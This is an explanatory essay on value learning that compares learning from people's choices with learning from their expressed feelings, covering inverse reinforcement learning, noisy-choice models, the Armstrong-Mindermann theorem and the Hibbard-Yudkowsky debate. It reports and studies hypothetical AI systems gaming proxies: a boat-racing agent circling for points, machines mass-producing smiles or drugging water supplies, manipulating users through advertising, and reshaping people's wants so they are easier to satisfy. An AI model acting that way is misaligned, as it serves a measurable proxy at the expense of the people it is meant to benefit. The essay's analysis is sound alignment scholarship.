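# Learning human values from what people do or from how they feel

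## Two kinds of evidence about what people want

In value learning, a machine infers what people value from evidence, instead of a programmer writing those values into it. Most of the evidence is either what people do or how they show they feel. Actions include choosing, buying, and continuing or ceasing to use a product. Feelings show in facial expressions, emotional reactions, and what people say when asked whether they are happy. A machine can learn from either kind of evidence, and the two can support opposite conclusions about the same event.

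### Why a machine would have to learn values

A goal stated outright in a few words leaves out most of what people care about. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes CoastRunners, a boat-racing computer game in which programmers trained an artificial player to get the highest score it could. The player went in circles, collecting points, and never finished the race. The score it pursued was a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters.

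A game is harmless, but Soares (2015), in *The Value Learning Problem*, imagines giving a far more capable machine the task of curing cancer. He points out that nothing in the task rules out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. The machine's designers could add prohibitions, but Soares doubts that this would help for long, because a system still trying to increase the same number will use the nearest method that nobody thought to forbid.

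His approach comes from image recognition. Programmers can't write down a rule that picks out cats in a video, but they can train a recogniser on labelled examples. Value learning tries to do the same with outcomes instead of cats. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Stuart Russell similarly argues that outside the laboratory, people can seldom specify their objectives completely and correctly, so a machine should start out unsure of those objectives and gather evidence about them as it goes.

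A reward function assigns each outcome a number, which a learning system tries to make as large as possible. In CoastRunners, the score was the reward function. A training signal is the recorded data that shows a learning system which outcomes or outputs count as better. In ordinary reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, designers supply the reward function. In value learning, the system has to infer it from a training signal. Inverse reinforcement learning, for example, infers a reward function that would explain observed behaviour.

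Daniel Dewey described one way to do this in 2011. According to a summary on LessWrong, an online forum on reasoning and AI, the machine has a set of possible utility functions (here, reward functions) and assigns each a probability based on what it has observed. It then rates each option by its expected value across the whole set.

In an example with invented numbers, a machine serving snacks at a party starts with two equally likely hypotheses about a guest. Either he likes crisps and wants more, or he would rather stop but cannot while the bowl is in reach. The guest finishes the bowl. Suppose a guest who wants more would finish it nine times in ten, and a guest who would rather stop, six times in ten. The probability that he wants more then rises to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.30), or 60 per cent. If a refill is worth +1 to a guest who wants it and −1 to one who does not, its expected value is +0.2,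 so the machine refills the bowl.

The next morning, the guest says he wishes he had stopped. Suppose that, among guests who finish a bowl, one in ten who wanted more would say this, compared with seven in ten who wanted to stop. The probability that he wanted more then falls to 0.06 / (0.06 + 0.28), or about 18 per cent, and the expected value of another refill falls to about −0.65.

The empty bowl barely changed the machine's beliefs because it was likely under both guesses about the guest. The remark changed them much more, since it was far more likely under one guess than the other. Both changes depend on the numbers for how often each sort of guest would finish the bowl or complain afterwards. The machine can't get those numbers by observing more empty bowls, so it needs some account of how wants produce behaviour and signs of feeling.

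### From the bowl to the machine

The example of the bowl comes from Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*. They describe a party guest who has eaten nearly all the crisps before he knows it, and ask whether the host would be right to conclude that he wants a refill. He may want one, or he may hope the host will put the bowl somewhere else. If the guest also smiles while he eats and feels some regret afterwards, the example covers every step between a person and a trained system.

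| Step | At the party |
|---|---|
| Situation | A full bowl of crisps stands within reach. |
| Perception | The guest notices the crisps, and loses track of how many he has eaten. |
| Feeling and choice | He enjoys the taste. He takes another handful. |
| Record | The host has an empty bowl, a photograph of a smile and, a day later, a remark about regret. |
| Learned reward function | Empty bowls score highly, or smiles do, or mornings without regret do. |
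| Optimised system | The machine refills the bowl, or does whatever brings out smiles, or moves the bowl away. |

The empty bowl is a behavioural signal, which is a training signal made of what people do, such as choosing, buying, continuing or leaving. The smile and the remark are affective signals, which are made of signs of feeling. The machine has only the record of these signals, so it has to infer what the guest wants by working backwards through his feeling or choice and through what he noticed or failed to notice.

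People reason backward like this about each other all the time, and psychologists have tried to write down the theory behind it. *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020) describes one version, in which outside events combine with a person's beliefs and desires to cause an emotion, and the emotion then causes both expressions and actions. So someone who sees a friend receive a gift and look surprised and happy can infer that the friend wanted the gift and did not expect it. Ong, Zaki and Goodman (2018), in *Computational Models of Emotion Inference in Theory of Mind*, call such a scheme an intuitive theory. An account of this intuitive theory could accurately describe how observers reason about emotions even if the observers were often wrong.

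Feeling and choice share a row in the table because each affects the other. Enjoyment leads the guest to the next handful, and the last handful leads to regret. An affective signal therefore depends heavily on when it is collected. In *The Experience of Succeeding and Failing at Self-Control*, Andrade and Hoyle (2022) asked people online to describe recent occasions when they had resisted an impulse or given in to one, and analysed 132 people's answers. After giving in, happiness made up 18 per cent of the emotions people named, guilt 16 per cent and regret 15 per cent. Pleasure was often followed by a worse feeling. Some people, for example, felt good and then regretful after eating past fullness. These are memories of the past two weeks rather than measurements made at the time, but they suggest that a machine could learn opposite things about the same guest from a camera at the party and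 a questionnaire the next morning.

The line between the two kinds of signal also needs care. A voluntary action is one the person chose among alternatives, rather than one that was forced, reflexive or compulsive. Buying the crisps was voluntary, but the twentieth handful, which the guest took without thinking, may not have been, although it emptied the bowl like any other. Some signs of feeling, in turn, take a deliberate act. Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *CharacterFlywheel*, describe how Meta trained chatbots for social conversation on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The company could record whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes of a reply and whether the user gave it a "love" emoji. Continuing is a behavioural signal, while the emoji is an affective one because it expresses a reaction, even though the user has to decide to tap it.

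### Decision utility and experienced utility

Economists have long defined the value of an outcome in two ways, which correspond fairly closely to the two kinds of signal. Decision utility is the value of an option that an observer infers from a person's choices. Experienced utility is how good or bad an outcome feels while a person lives through it.

Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997), in *Back to Bentham?*, use an example to separate what people choose from how they feel. A patient with severe amnesia owns two toasters. The one on the right works normally, but the one on the left gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and snatches his hand away. By the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters and will use either. An observer who only counted the slices he made in each would conclude that the toasters were equally good,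 but hearing him gasp would correct that mistake. Kahneman and colleagues argue that people with normal memories also misjudge past experiences and choose accordingly.

### The claim under test

The claim is that voluntary actions are easier for a machine to learn from than signs of feeling, and more reliable. A similar view has respected supporters. Russell calls human behaviour the "ultimate source of information" about human preferences, and UC San Diego Today's *a human centered approach to artificial intelligence* reports him saying in a talk that the evidence comes "through active choice". But behaviour in the broad sense includes smiling, and Russell's essay does not rank choices above expressions.

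Anyone who infers what people want directly from their choices is assuming revealed preference, the principle that people's choices show what they prefer. Some people have long doubted this principle. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics in Munich, contrasts revealed preferences with the preferences people would have if they were rational and informed, and concludes that actions may or may not reflect what people actually desire.

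"Easier and more reliable" runs together several things that could come apart, so the claim needs splitting into three questions:

1. Which signal is easier to collect and to read?
2. Which signal tracks welfare more accurately? Welfare is how well a person's life goes for that person, and theories differ on what it consists of.
3. Which signal survives being optimised, meaning that it still tracks welfare once a system works to produce as much of it as possible?

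A signal can be easy to collect but tell us little about what people want. A shop with millions of receipts may still not know whether its customers are better off. A signal that is accurate under ordinary conditions may also become inaccurate when a machine optimizes for it. Smiles probably track enjoyment well enough at most parties, but they would stop doing so if a machine found a way to produce smiles without enjoyment. Gabriel warns that fully optimizing a proxy can be disastrous even if the proxy is almost right.

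That warning seems to apply to both kinds of signal. In 2001, Bill Hibbard proposed having machines pursue recognisable signs of human happiness. Soares objects that a capable machine would mass-produce mechanical imitations of happy people. As for actions, Russell argues that a system which selects social media posts to maximise clicks will learn to make its users more predictable in what they click. Nie and colleagues had both kinds of signal, and judged models that predict them unsuitable as direct targets for reinforcement learning.

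### The case for each

The first argument for learning from actions is that data on them are plentiful. Online platforms routinely record every user's clicks, viewing time and visits without asking them anything. Gabriel says in favour of revealed preferences that the data are accessible to the machine and that welfare economists have studied the approach thoroughly.

People also give something up when they act. A purchase takes money and a long conversation takes time that the person could have spent elsewhere, which gives people some reason to choose with care. A polite smile takes almost no effort. Giving something up is evidence that the person wanted what they chose, though weaker evidence than it looks, because regret can come too late to affect the choice, as it did for the guest with the crisps after his last handful.

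Some values are not about feelings at all. One of Andrade and Hoyle's participants, who was strongly agoraphobic, went to a city council meeting to argue for something that mattered to them, and was anxious both before and after it. A system that learned only from signs of distress would have kept this person at home, but their decision to go indicates that the issue was worth the anxiety. The participant also reported feeling good about having gone, so an affective signal would have caught some of this if someone had asked the right question. Even Kahneman and colleagues, who want economists to take experience seriously again, limit their analysis to cases where a separate value judgement has already made experience the relevant measure, and they accept that this excludes some human outcomes.

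Economists had two standard reasons for leaving feelings aside, and the case for affective signals has to answer both. The first is that nobody can observe or measure a private experience. Kahneman and colleagues reply that the loudness of a noise is private too, yet psychologists measure it regularly, because the relation between the physical sound and the reported loudness has a similar form across people. They say the same of the pleasure of sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. Reports and bodily signs of pleasure agree only imperfectly, but they overlap enough to be useful. This is some evidence that a laboratory can measure feelings, but much weaker evidence that a company can infer them from a million people's faces.

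The other reason is that choices already contain the information, since rational people who want pleasant experiences will choose them. The toasters are a direct counterexample. At best, a choice reflects what the person expected, so an observer needs later evidence to learn how it turned out. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of an online platform, a user can stay for a long session and get very little out of it, because impulse determines whether they look at the next item. A platform that assumes that choices reveal preferences will mistake the long session for satisfaction, even if its only aim is to make its users happy.

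The economist Richard Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his dinner guests because he worried they were spoiling their appetites, according to UChicago News' *Prof. Richard Thaler delivers Nobel Prize lecture* (2017). The guests, all economists, were happy he did. Neither their eating nor a photograph of them enjoying the nuts would have shown that they'd be glad to lose the bowl. Their reactions could show Thaler that removing it was right only after he had done it.

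## Learning from voluntary actions

People can guess what others want by watching what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning turns such guesses into a calculation by looking for a reward function that would explain the observed behaviour. According to LessWrong, Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, partly because people and animals have no reward function that an outsider can see directly. Two years later, he and Andrew Ng published three algorithms for it in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*.

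### Working back from behaviour to a reward

The inputs to the calculation are the states the person can be in, the actions she can take, the chance that each action moves her from one state to another, and her policy, meaning the action she takes in each state. Ng and Russell assume that she acts optimally, so the task is to find rewards that make her policy the best one available.

Suppose a person can spend each evening in a library or a television room, and always goes to the library. This is her best policy exactly when an evening in the library is worth at least as much to her as an evening of television. A machine watching her can learn only this inequality.

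Ng and Russell proved a general version. As The Gradient's *Learning from humans* presents it, a policy of always taking action 1 is optimal if and only if, for every other action a,

(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state, while P₁ and Pₐ hold the probabilities of moving between states under action 1 and action a. The number γ, which is below 1, makes later rewards count for less, and I is the identity matrix. The term (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward that the person collects from each state onwards if she keeps taking action 1. The inequality therefore means that switching to another action for one step never leads, on average, to a better state. For the two rooms, it means that the library is worth at least as much as the television room.

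Because these conditions are linear, a computer can quickly find rewards that satisfy them, but far too many rewards do. The library could be worth 10 and television 0, or the library 1 and television 0.99. Both could even be worth 0, since every policy is optimal when nothing has any value. Ng and Russell deal with this problem, called degeneracy, by adding two rules of thumb. They prefer rewards that make the observed action better than the next best one by as much as possible, up to a cap, and they prefer small rewards that are zero in most states.

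If the cap is 1 in either direction, the preference for a wide gap would by itself give the library +1 and television −1. The −1 implies that the person dislikes television, but nothing she did shows this. She may enjoy television but enjoy reading more.

In practice, a machine seldom has a person's full policy, only recordings of their behavior, such as a few hundred car journeys. Ng and Russell's third algorithm describes each moment by a few features, such as average speed, and treats the reward as a weighted sum of them. It starts with random weights and a random driving policy, then adjusts the weights so that the recorded journeys score better than its own driving by the widest possible margin. It trains a new policy on those weights, adds it to the set of policies compared with the recordings, and repeats. The final weights estimate how much the driver cares about each feature. Ng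 and Russell wanted the weights rather than a copy of the driving because a reward function is more compact and carries over better to new circumstances.

### Choices with some noise in them

People do not always take the best action open to them, so a method that assumes they do will sometimes fail to find any sensible reward. As AIhub's *Understanding the impact of misspecification in inverse reinforcement learning* (2023) explains, nobody can infer a reward function from a policy without assuming something about how the two are related. The most common assumption is the noisy-choice formula, also known as Boltzmann rationality:

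P(action) ∝ exp(β × value)

The machine computes exp(β × value) for every option and divides each result by the total to get the probability that the person picks that option. β measures how closely her choices follow the values. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she comes closer to always picking the best option. In between, she makes small mistakes more often than large ones.

Suppose a shopper is choosing between A and B. One is worth 1 to her and the other 0, and the machine starts by assigning equal probability to each case. With β = 1, she picks A with probability e / (e + 1), or about 0.73, if she prefers A, and about 0.27 if she prefers B. The probability that she picks A three times in a row is 0.73³, or about 0.39, if she prefers A, and 0.27³, or about 0.02, if she prefers B. After observing three such choices, the machine raises its probability that she prefers A from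 0.5 to about 0.95.

Suppose half of her actions are impulses, and the impulse is always to take A, perhaps because the shop keeps it beside the till. She picks A with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.73, or 0.87, if she prefers it, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.27, or 0.63, if she does not. The same three choices now raise the machine's confidence that she prefers A to only about 0.72. She would have to pick A ten times in a row for it to reach 0.95.

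A single choice of B would be much stronger evidence of her preference, because no impulse could have produced it. After three As and one B, a machine that allowed for the impulses would assign a probability of only 0.48 to her preferring A, while one that treated every purchase as a choice would still assign 0.88.

### Which actions were voluntary?

In that example the machine was given how many of her actions were impulses. A real machine would have to infer this from the same purchases. It might start with two equally likely explanations: the shopper chooses according to the formula, or she can't help taking A. Three As in a row are certain if she can't help it, and have a probability of at most 0.39 if she is choosing. The machine would then assign a probability of 83 per cent to compulsion, and only 58 per cent to her preferring A. A higher β would lower the probability of compulsion,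 but a careful chooser who prefers A and a person who can't help taking it would then produce nearly identical records.

Compulsion is only one way an action can fail to be voluntary. In *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) describe someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every time this person smokes and still be wrong about what they value.

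Habit is harder to spot, since the person might or might not choose a habitual action on reflection. LessWrong describes two ways of reading inconsistent choices. Thomas Nielsen and Finn Jensen treat them as random deviations from the person's true values, while Luke Muehlhauser and Louie Helm suggest that habits sometimes overrule deliberate choice. Random deviations should average out over a long record, but deviations caused by a habit all go in the same direction, so a longer record only makes the machine more confident in its mistake.

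Sometimes a person never had an alternative that the machine treats as available. Evans and colleagues describe a walker who passes a noodle shop and eats at a vegetarian café. If the noodle shop was open, the walk suggests that he prefers the café. But it may have been closed, and one person who saw the route guessed that he had set out for noodles, found the shop shut and settled for the café. His route is the same in both cases, so distinguishing them would require a record of what was open and what he believed was open.

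Coercion also removes alternatives, or makes them so bad that they hardly count. If someone hands over a wallet at knifepoint, a machine with only bank records might conclude that the victim was generous. Even a machine that could see the knife would learn only that the victim preferred losing the money to being stabbed.

### Telling goals from errors

Noise can help with degeneracy. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, starts from the old finding that even perfect knowledge of optimal behaviour does not determine the reward, and offers a solution for a kind of decision problem in which choices are partly random. If the shopper always took A, the machine would learn only that A is worth more to her. If she takes it 73 per cent of the time and β is 1, the machine can calculate that the difference in value is 1.

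But the frequencies determine only the product of β and the difference in value. If β were 2, the same frequencies would mean a difference of 0.5. If β were −1, so that she tended to pick whatever she liked least, the frequencies would mean that B was worth 1 more than A.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that this problem is general. They divide a person into a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into actions and includes the person's biases and mistakes. Running the planner on the reward function produces the person's policy, so p(R) = π. The machine sees only π and has to recover both R and p. But every reward function fits every policy, because any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores its input and always produces π.

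Three pairs are especially easy to construct. Applied to the party guest who empties the bowl of crisps, they come out like this:

| Explanation | What the guest wants | How he chooses | What a machine trying to help would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | Exactly what he does at each moment | Takes the best action every time | Let him carry on |
| Anti-rational | The opposite of what he does | Takes the worst action every time | Stop him at every turn |
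| Indifferent | Nothing | Acts the same way whatever he wants | Anything at all |

Observing the guest for longer would not show which explanation is right. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the machine can predict what he would do in every situation, and all three explanations fit his behaviour perfectly. They also adapt an earlier result about how much the machine could lose because of this uncertainty: whatever it does, some reward function makes its loss at least half as large as the worst loss possible.

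The same difficulty arises with ordinary people, not only with the implausible planners that the theorem allows. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which beats anything Bob could have except four tens, and Bob has been betting confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win the money and believe that Bob doesn't have four tens, because the odds are against it. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe that he does have them, because he is betting so confidently. The two goals are opposites, but each leads to the same call when combined with the matching belief about Bob's cards.

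None of this matters if a system only has to imitate people. *What is ambitious value learning?*, a post in an online series on value learning, distinguishes such systems from those meant to do better for people than they could do for themselves. An imitator can copy Alice's call without knowing what it was for, but a system that plays for her has to know whether she wants to win.

### Why simpler explanations do not help

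Scientists usually reject absurd explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann's main argument is that a machine could not do the same here. They measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

Any explanation that fits contains the guest's policy, because running his planner on his wants reproduces his behaviour. So no explanation can be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy alone. The three in the table are only slightly longer than that program. The rational one, for example, consists of the policy plus an instruction to award one point for whatever the policy does. All three are therefore nearly as simple as an explanation can be.

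A sensible account of the guest has to include much more, because it must record how strongly each bias affects each decision. Armstrong and Mindermann cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods. The effect was apparently stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of what those people wanted would have to quantify effects like this one in every situation they might face.

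Even if a machine found the sensible account of a person's behaviour, a preference for simplicity couldn't distinguish it from an account in which the person wants the exact opposite. Putting a minus sign in front of both the person's wants and the planner produces the same behaviour, and the two signs add almost nothing to the program's length.

Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge weak points in their argument. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest, so their results hold only for languages that are "reasonable" in a sense they define. They conjecture that the sensible account is long, partly because thousands of years of thought about human rationality have not produced a short one. The argument about the minus signs does not depend on this conjecture. They also tried measures other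 than length, including one that counts a program's running time, and the problem remained.

The problem gets worse when the machine can influence the person. Armstrong and Mindermann mention systems that show people manipulative advertisements and then infer from the purchases that people like the product. In their formal version, a machine can leave someone alone or push him into pursuing a new goal. If he pursues the new goal competently, he may really want it now, or the machine may have overridden wants that he still has. Even a machine that assigns a very low probability to his really wanting the new goal could do best by pushing him, as long as that goal is easy enough to satisfy.

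### Adding assumptions about people

Armstrong and Mindermann leave open the possibility that machines can learn what people want. People constantly judge each other's wants and mistakes, and their judgements often agree. The theorem applies to people too, so they must be relying on shared assumptions that go beyond what they observe and a preference for simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, and propose that designers find a minimal set and build it into the machine.

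In the discussion under *What is ambitious value learning?*, a reader suggests that the machine should first learn how people want their lives to go while they work out their values, and then learn the rest only from lives of that kind. The post's author replies that this assumes people may be mistaken in anything they do except what they say about how they want to live. The reader answers that he is almost certainly mistaken about that too. For instance, he wants to be free from manipulation only because he doesn't know a safe way to let an AI argue with him about his values. The author agrees that the assumption is wrong, but thinks a machine using it might still get close enough for a very good outcome.

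Another natural assumption is that regret is a sign of error. The smoker's regret makes his smoking look like a compulsion, and the guest's remark the next morning makes the empty bowl look like a lapse. This is a serious problem for the claim that actions are the better evidence, because deciding which actions were voluntary may require signs of feeling. But the theorem applies to those signs too. Saying "I wish I had stopped" is an action, so it is part of the policy, and an anti-rational guest would say it when he was glad he had gone on. The machine can learn from the remark only if it assumes that regret is usually sincere and usually right.

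It is also unclear whose assumptions a designer should use. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky in which people disagreed about the rational answers to a well-known puzzle about gambles, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Other research they cite found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Assumptions that vary this much may be good enough for smoking, where most people agree about what the mistake is, but they seem much less reliable for a person who works eighty hours a week.

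### Building in known biases

Psychologists have already described many human errors in detail, and a machine could use those descriptions. Evans and colleagues do this for temptation. In their model, a person divides the value of a reward by 1 + kd, where d is the delay and k measures impatience. With k at 1 and the delay in days, $100 today is worth 100 and $110 tomorrow is worth 55, so the person takes the $100. If both payments are thirty days further away, they are worth about 3.2 and 3.4, so she plans to wait for the $110, but when the thirtieth day comes she takes the $100 instead.

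Evans and colleagues apply this to people walking through a small grid of restaurants. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, but it passes a doughnut shop, and she goes into the shop instead. She did not foresee that the doughnuts would tempt her once she was close. Beth wants the same things but foresees the temptation, so she takes a longer route that avoids the shop.

The machine then uses Bayes' rule to work backwards from the observed route. It models many possible people, who differ in their values, beliefs, impatience and noise, and calculates how likely each would be to take that route.

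In one test, the walker eats doughnuts on two days out of three and takes Beth's long route to the café on the other. A model that doesn't account for temptation infers that the walker prefers doughnuts and treats the detour as noise. Evans and colleagues' model gives a probability of 0.59 that the walker prefers the café, because someone who would be happy to eat doughnuts would have little reason to take the detour.

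Of 50 people asked the same question, 54 per cent said that the walker preferred the café. This is close to the model's answer, but with a margin of error of 7 points it also fits an even split. The walker was a drawing, so there was no true preference to check against. The experiment therefore tests only whether the model reasons about temptation as people do, and people could be wrong about each other's preferences.

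An observer who correctly models a person's bias can learn more about what that person values than if the person were rational. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a situation in which a rational person walks away from a hole regardless of which of two rewards is larger, so an observer learns nothing about the rewards. An optimist takes the risk and heads for the larger reward, so an observer who knows he is an optimist can tell which one he values more.

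Modeling the wrong bias can do damage, though. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who expects a paper to take two weeks, starts it a month early, and still misses the deadline because she underestimated the work. A machine that modeled only impatience might infer that she enjoys writing late into the night, and delete the draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

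### Learning the biases from data

Shah and colleagues tried to avoid assuming a particular bias in advance by training a neural network to learn how a person plans. They simulated people moving around grids of 14 by 14 squares, with rewards or penalties on seven squares in each grid. Some of the simulated people planned optimally. Others were short-sighted, overconfident, underconfident or prone to temptation, and each type also had a noisy version. To score the inferred rewards, they calculated what share of the maximum possible reward a planner could earn by pursuing them.

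Shah and colleagues could not drop assumptions altogether, because the theorem rules that out. Both of their methods assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. One method also used 7,000 examples with known true rewards to learn the biases before inferring the rewards in 1,000 others. The other method had no known rewards, so they started the network as a nearly optimal planner and let it adjust from there.

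Learning the biases improved the results. Averaged over all the simulated people, the method with known rewards scored about 90 per cent and the one that started near the optimum scored about 86. The same kind of network scored about 80 when it assumed noisy choice and 67 when it assumed perfect choice.

Much of the gain was lost because a neural network plans only approximately. When the simulated person was optimal and the machine used an exact planning calculation instead of the network, it scored 98 per cent, against about 87 for the network that had learned from known rewards. But the same calculation scored only about 9 per cent when the person was optimal apart from some noise, because its model of the person no longer fit.

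When Shah and colleagues removed the nearly optimal start and trained the network from scratch, the score fell to about 3 per cent, yet this version predicted behaviour best. For optimal people on new grids, it predicted about 72 per cent of actions correctly, compared with about 64 per cent for the version with the good start. It did this despite having learned almost nothing about what these people wanted, as the theorem allows. A company that chose between two such models of its users by how well they predicted clicks would pick the one that had learned less about what users want.

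No real people took part in these experiments, and Shah and colleagues doubt that people have the same biases in different kinds of task. They conclude that, for the foreseeable future, machines will need to combine learning from data with built-in knowledge of human biases.

### Changing how people answer

Designers can try to bring people's answers closer to the model instead of fitting the model to people. Russell's *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes a version of value learning called "assistance games", in which a machine has to serve a goal that only the human knows, and the human can act in ways meant to teach the machine. Someone who knows that a machine is learning from her choices can make them easier to interpret.

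Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues, in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tested whether people can learn to choose in the way a preference model predicts. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of outputs and a program fits a reward function to their answers. The fit usually relies on the noisy-choice formula, with each option's value equal to the total reward it contains.

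People may not compare options that way. In the experiments, they compared short clips of a car that lost a point for every move, gained one for each coin, and gained 50 for reaching a goal. Suppose the car collects two coins while driving away from the goal in one clip, and heads straight for the goal without reaching it in the other. Someone who adds up the points prefers the first clip, while someone who judges the quality of the decisions prefers the second. If a program assumes that a person adds up points when she is judging decisions, it will underestimate how much coins matter to her.

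Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried three remedies. Some participants saw the relevant totals beside each clip, others were trained to compare clips in one way, and others answered a reworded question. Showing the totals and training people both brought answers close to the intended model, whichever model that was. But designers can show the totals only if they already know the reward function, so this method can only demonstrate that the idea works. When people had to apply their training to a new kind of task, they did not conform to one of the models at all, possibly because the effort tired them. Rewording the question takes almost no effort, but its effects were significant only for some models in some settings.

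These experiments address one of the theorem's assumptions, about how a person turns values into answers. They do not settle whether the values behind the answers are the right ones to learn. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also mention earlier findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they believe their answers will train a system, because they want to teach it better norms. The choices they make then differ from those they would make in private, though they may be more considered.

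The remedies also work only when the machine can be used to ask people questions. Most records of what people buy and watch come from people who were not trying to tell a machine anything, and nobody can now reword the choices they were given.

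## Learning from faces and voices

People smile, wince and sigh, mostly without meaning to communicate anything. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed building machines that would take their values from these reactions.

### Hibbard's proposal

Hibbard's proposal, which its critic Eliezer Yudkowsky (2006) quotes at length, has two stages. Engineers first train a fairly simple machine to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. They then build this recogniser into a more intelligent machine, which it rewards when people seem happy and penalises when they seem unhappy. The second machine also learns to predict how happy people will be, and it picks the action that it expects to lead to the highest total score from the recogniser. Hibbard preferred this to laws for machines because he thought machines should want people to be happy.

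Inverse reinforcement learning treats choices, such as a shopper taking A three times, as evidence about a value that can't be observed directly. Hibbard instead used signs of feeling as the goal itself. His machine is designed to increase the recogniser's score, so it doesn't need to infer anything further from it.

### Cases nobody labelled

Yudkowsky, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, had two objections. One is that labelled examples do not determine how a recogniser will classify anything new. *Magical Categories* argues this by counting possible concepts. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2^65,536 possible pictures. A concept such as "smile" classifies every picture as yes or no, so there are 2^(2^65,536) possible concepts.

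The same count is easier to follow with a picture two pixels on a side. It has four pixels, so there are 16 possible pictures and 65,536 ways of sorting them into smiles and non-smiles. If someone labels ten of the pictures, 64 ways of sorting still agree with every label. Each of the other six pictures counts as a smile in exactly half of those 64, so the labels alone give no reason to class it either way.

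Learning programs overcome this because their design favours some concepts over others, but they may favour the wrong one. Yudkowsky tells a story, which he admits may be a legend, about a neural network meant to spot camouflaged tanks for the US Army. It sorted the researchers' test photographs perfectly but did no better than chance when the Pentagon tested it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the scenes without tanks on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognise the weather.

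The training pictures for Hibbard's recogniser might include smiles, frowns, cats and cars. Years later, the machine can build things out of molecules and comes across a microscopic smiley face. All the old labels are consistent with either counting this as a smile or not counting it. Hibbard finds the right answer obvious, but Yudkowsky thinks this is because Hibbard knows what he wants the machine to do. For a different purpose, such as sorting paintings, a person would count the Mona Lisa's painted smile as a smile.

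Hibbard (2006) answered in *Reply to AIRisk* that he had never proposed using the army's kind of network. He wrote that by the time anyone could build a superintelligence, recognisers would be more accurate than people, and a microscopic smiley would not fool them. He also called the objection contradictory because it supposes a machine clever enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley from a face.

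Yudkowsky answered, "The AI *is* the code." He argued that the machine does not receive the recogniser as separate code that it can check and reject if faulty. While the machine is too weak to make microscopic smileys, nobody corrects it for counting them. By the time it can make them, the frowns of a few programmers count for very little against the number of smileys it could produce.

Hibbard is right about the example, because anyone worried about smileys can put some in the training set and label them as wrong. But this works only for cases that someone has thought of, and Yudkowsky's argument concerns cases that no one has thought of. One reader of *Magical Categories* suggested a more plausible case, in which the machine makes everyone deeply content by putting a drug in the water supply. A face recogniser that classified these people as smiling would be correct, because their smiles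 would be real.

### A machine that knows the difference

In his other objection, Yudkowsky grants Hibbard a perfect recogniser, one that counts exactly the facial expressions Hibbard would call smiles. A weak machine can get smiles only by pleasing people, so the design seems to work. A powerful one has other methods, and Yudkowsky imagines it wiring a face into a permanent smile and making copies. Such a machine may understand that nobody is happy, but this makes no difference to what it does, because its reward depends on smiles.

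A comment below Yudkowsky's post by Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, gives Hibbard some support on the first objection but none on the second. Legg thought that intelligence requires the ability to form deep and reliable abstractions, so a superintelligent machine would not confuse smiling faces with happy people. It might still fill the world with happy faces, but only if that were its goal. He also called the goal of maximising happy faces too shallow to capture what its designers intended.

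Yudkowsky had written that a happiness recogniser would be satisfied by a euphoria drug, or by quintillions of tiny mannequins. Hibbard (2003) replied that this described a crude reflex. He argued that an intelligent mind predicts the long-term effects of its actions, so it would come to associate happiness with family, food, freedom and worthwhile work, and unhappiness with loneliness and drug addiction. He compared this to a baby, which starts by valuing warmth, milk and smiles, and as it learns, attaches these simple values to a rich understanding of its mother. Hibbard added that he loved the sound of happiness in his wife's voice and had never considered replacing her with a doll and a tape recording.

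People seem to develop in something like this way, but the comparison assumes what it needs to show. A machine that predicts well will learn that a good family life leads to smiles. If drugs and mannequins also lead to smiles, it will learn that too, and then choose whichever produces more smiles. Hibbard does not say what in his design would make the machine prefer family life.

In 2004 he changed the design so that the machine would keep relearning what happiness looks like, guided by whether people agreed with its judgements. Yudkowsky thought this only moved the problem to how the machine recognised agreement. It would fill space with whatever it classed as a programmer saying "Yes, that's happiness!", and the things it classed as happy could be hydrogen atoms, which are easy to make.

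By 2008 Hibbard wanted the machine to value people's "long-term life satisfaction" instead of their expressions. Hibbard (2012), in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column*, concedes that such a machine would modify people to make them easier to satisfy. He credits Marcus Hutter and Daniel Dewey with stating the general problem earlier. Dewey's method of weighing several possible reward functions was partly a response to it. Hibbard still rejects the claim about smiley faces but calls it moot.

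His concession goes further than the objection he rejected. The machine he describes doesn't misclassify or fake anything, and even a perfect measure of satisfaction would show that everyone it has altered is satisfied. The problem is that it changed what people want because that was easier than giving them what they already wanted.

### Would voluntary action be safer?

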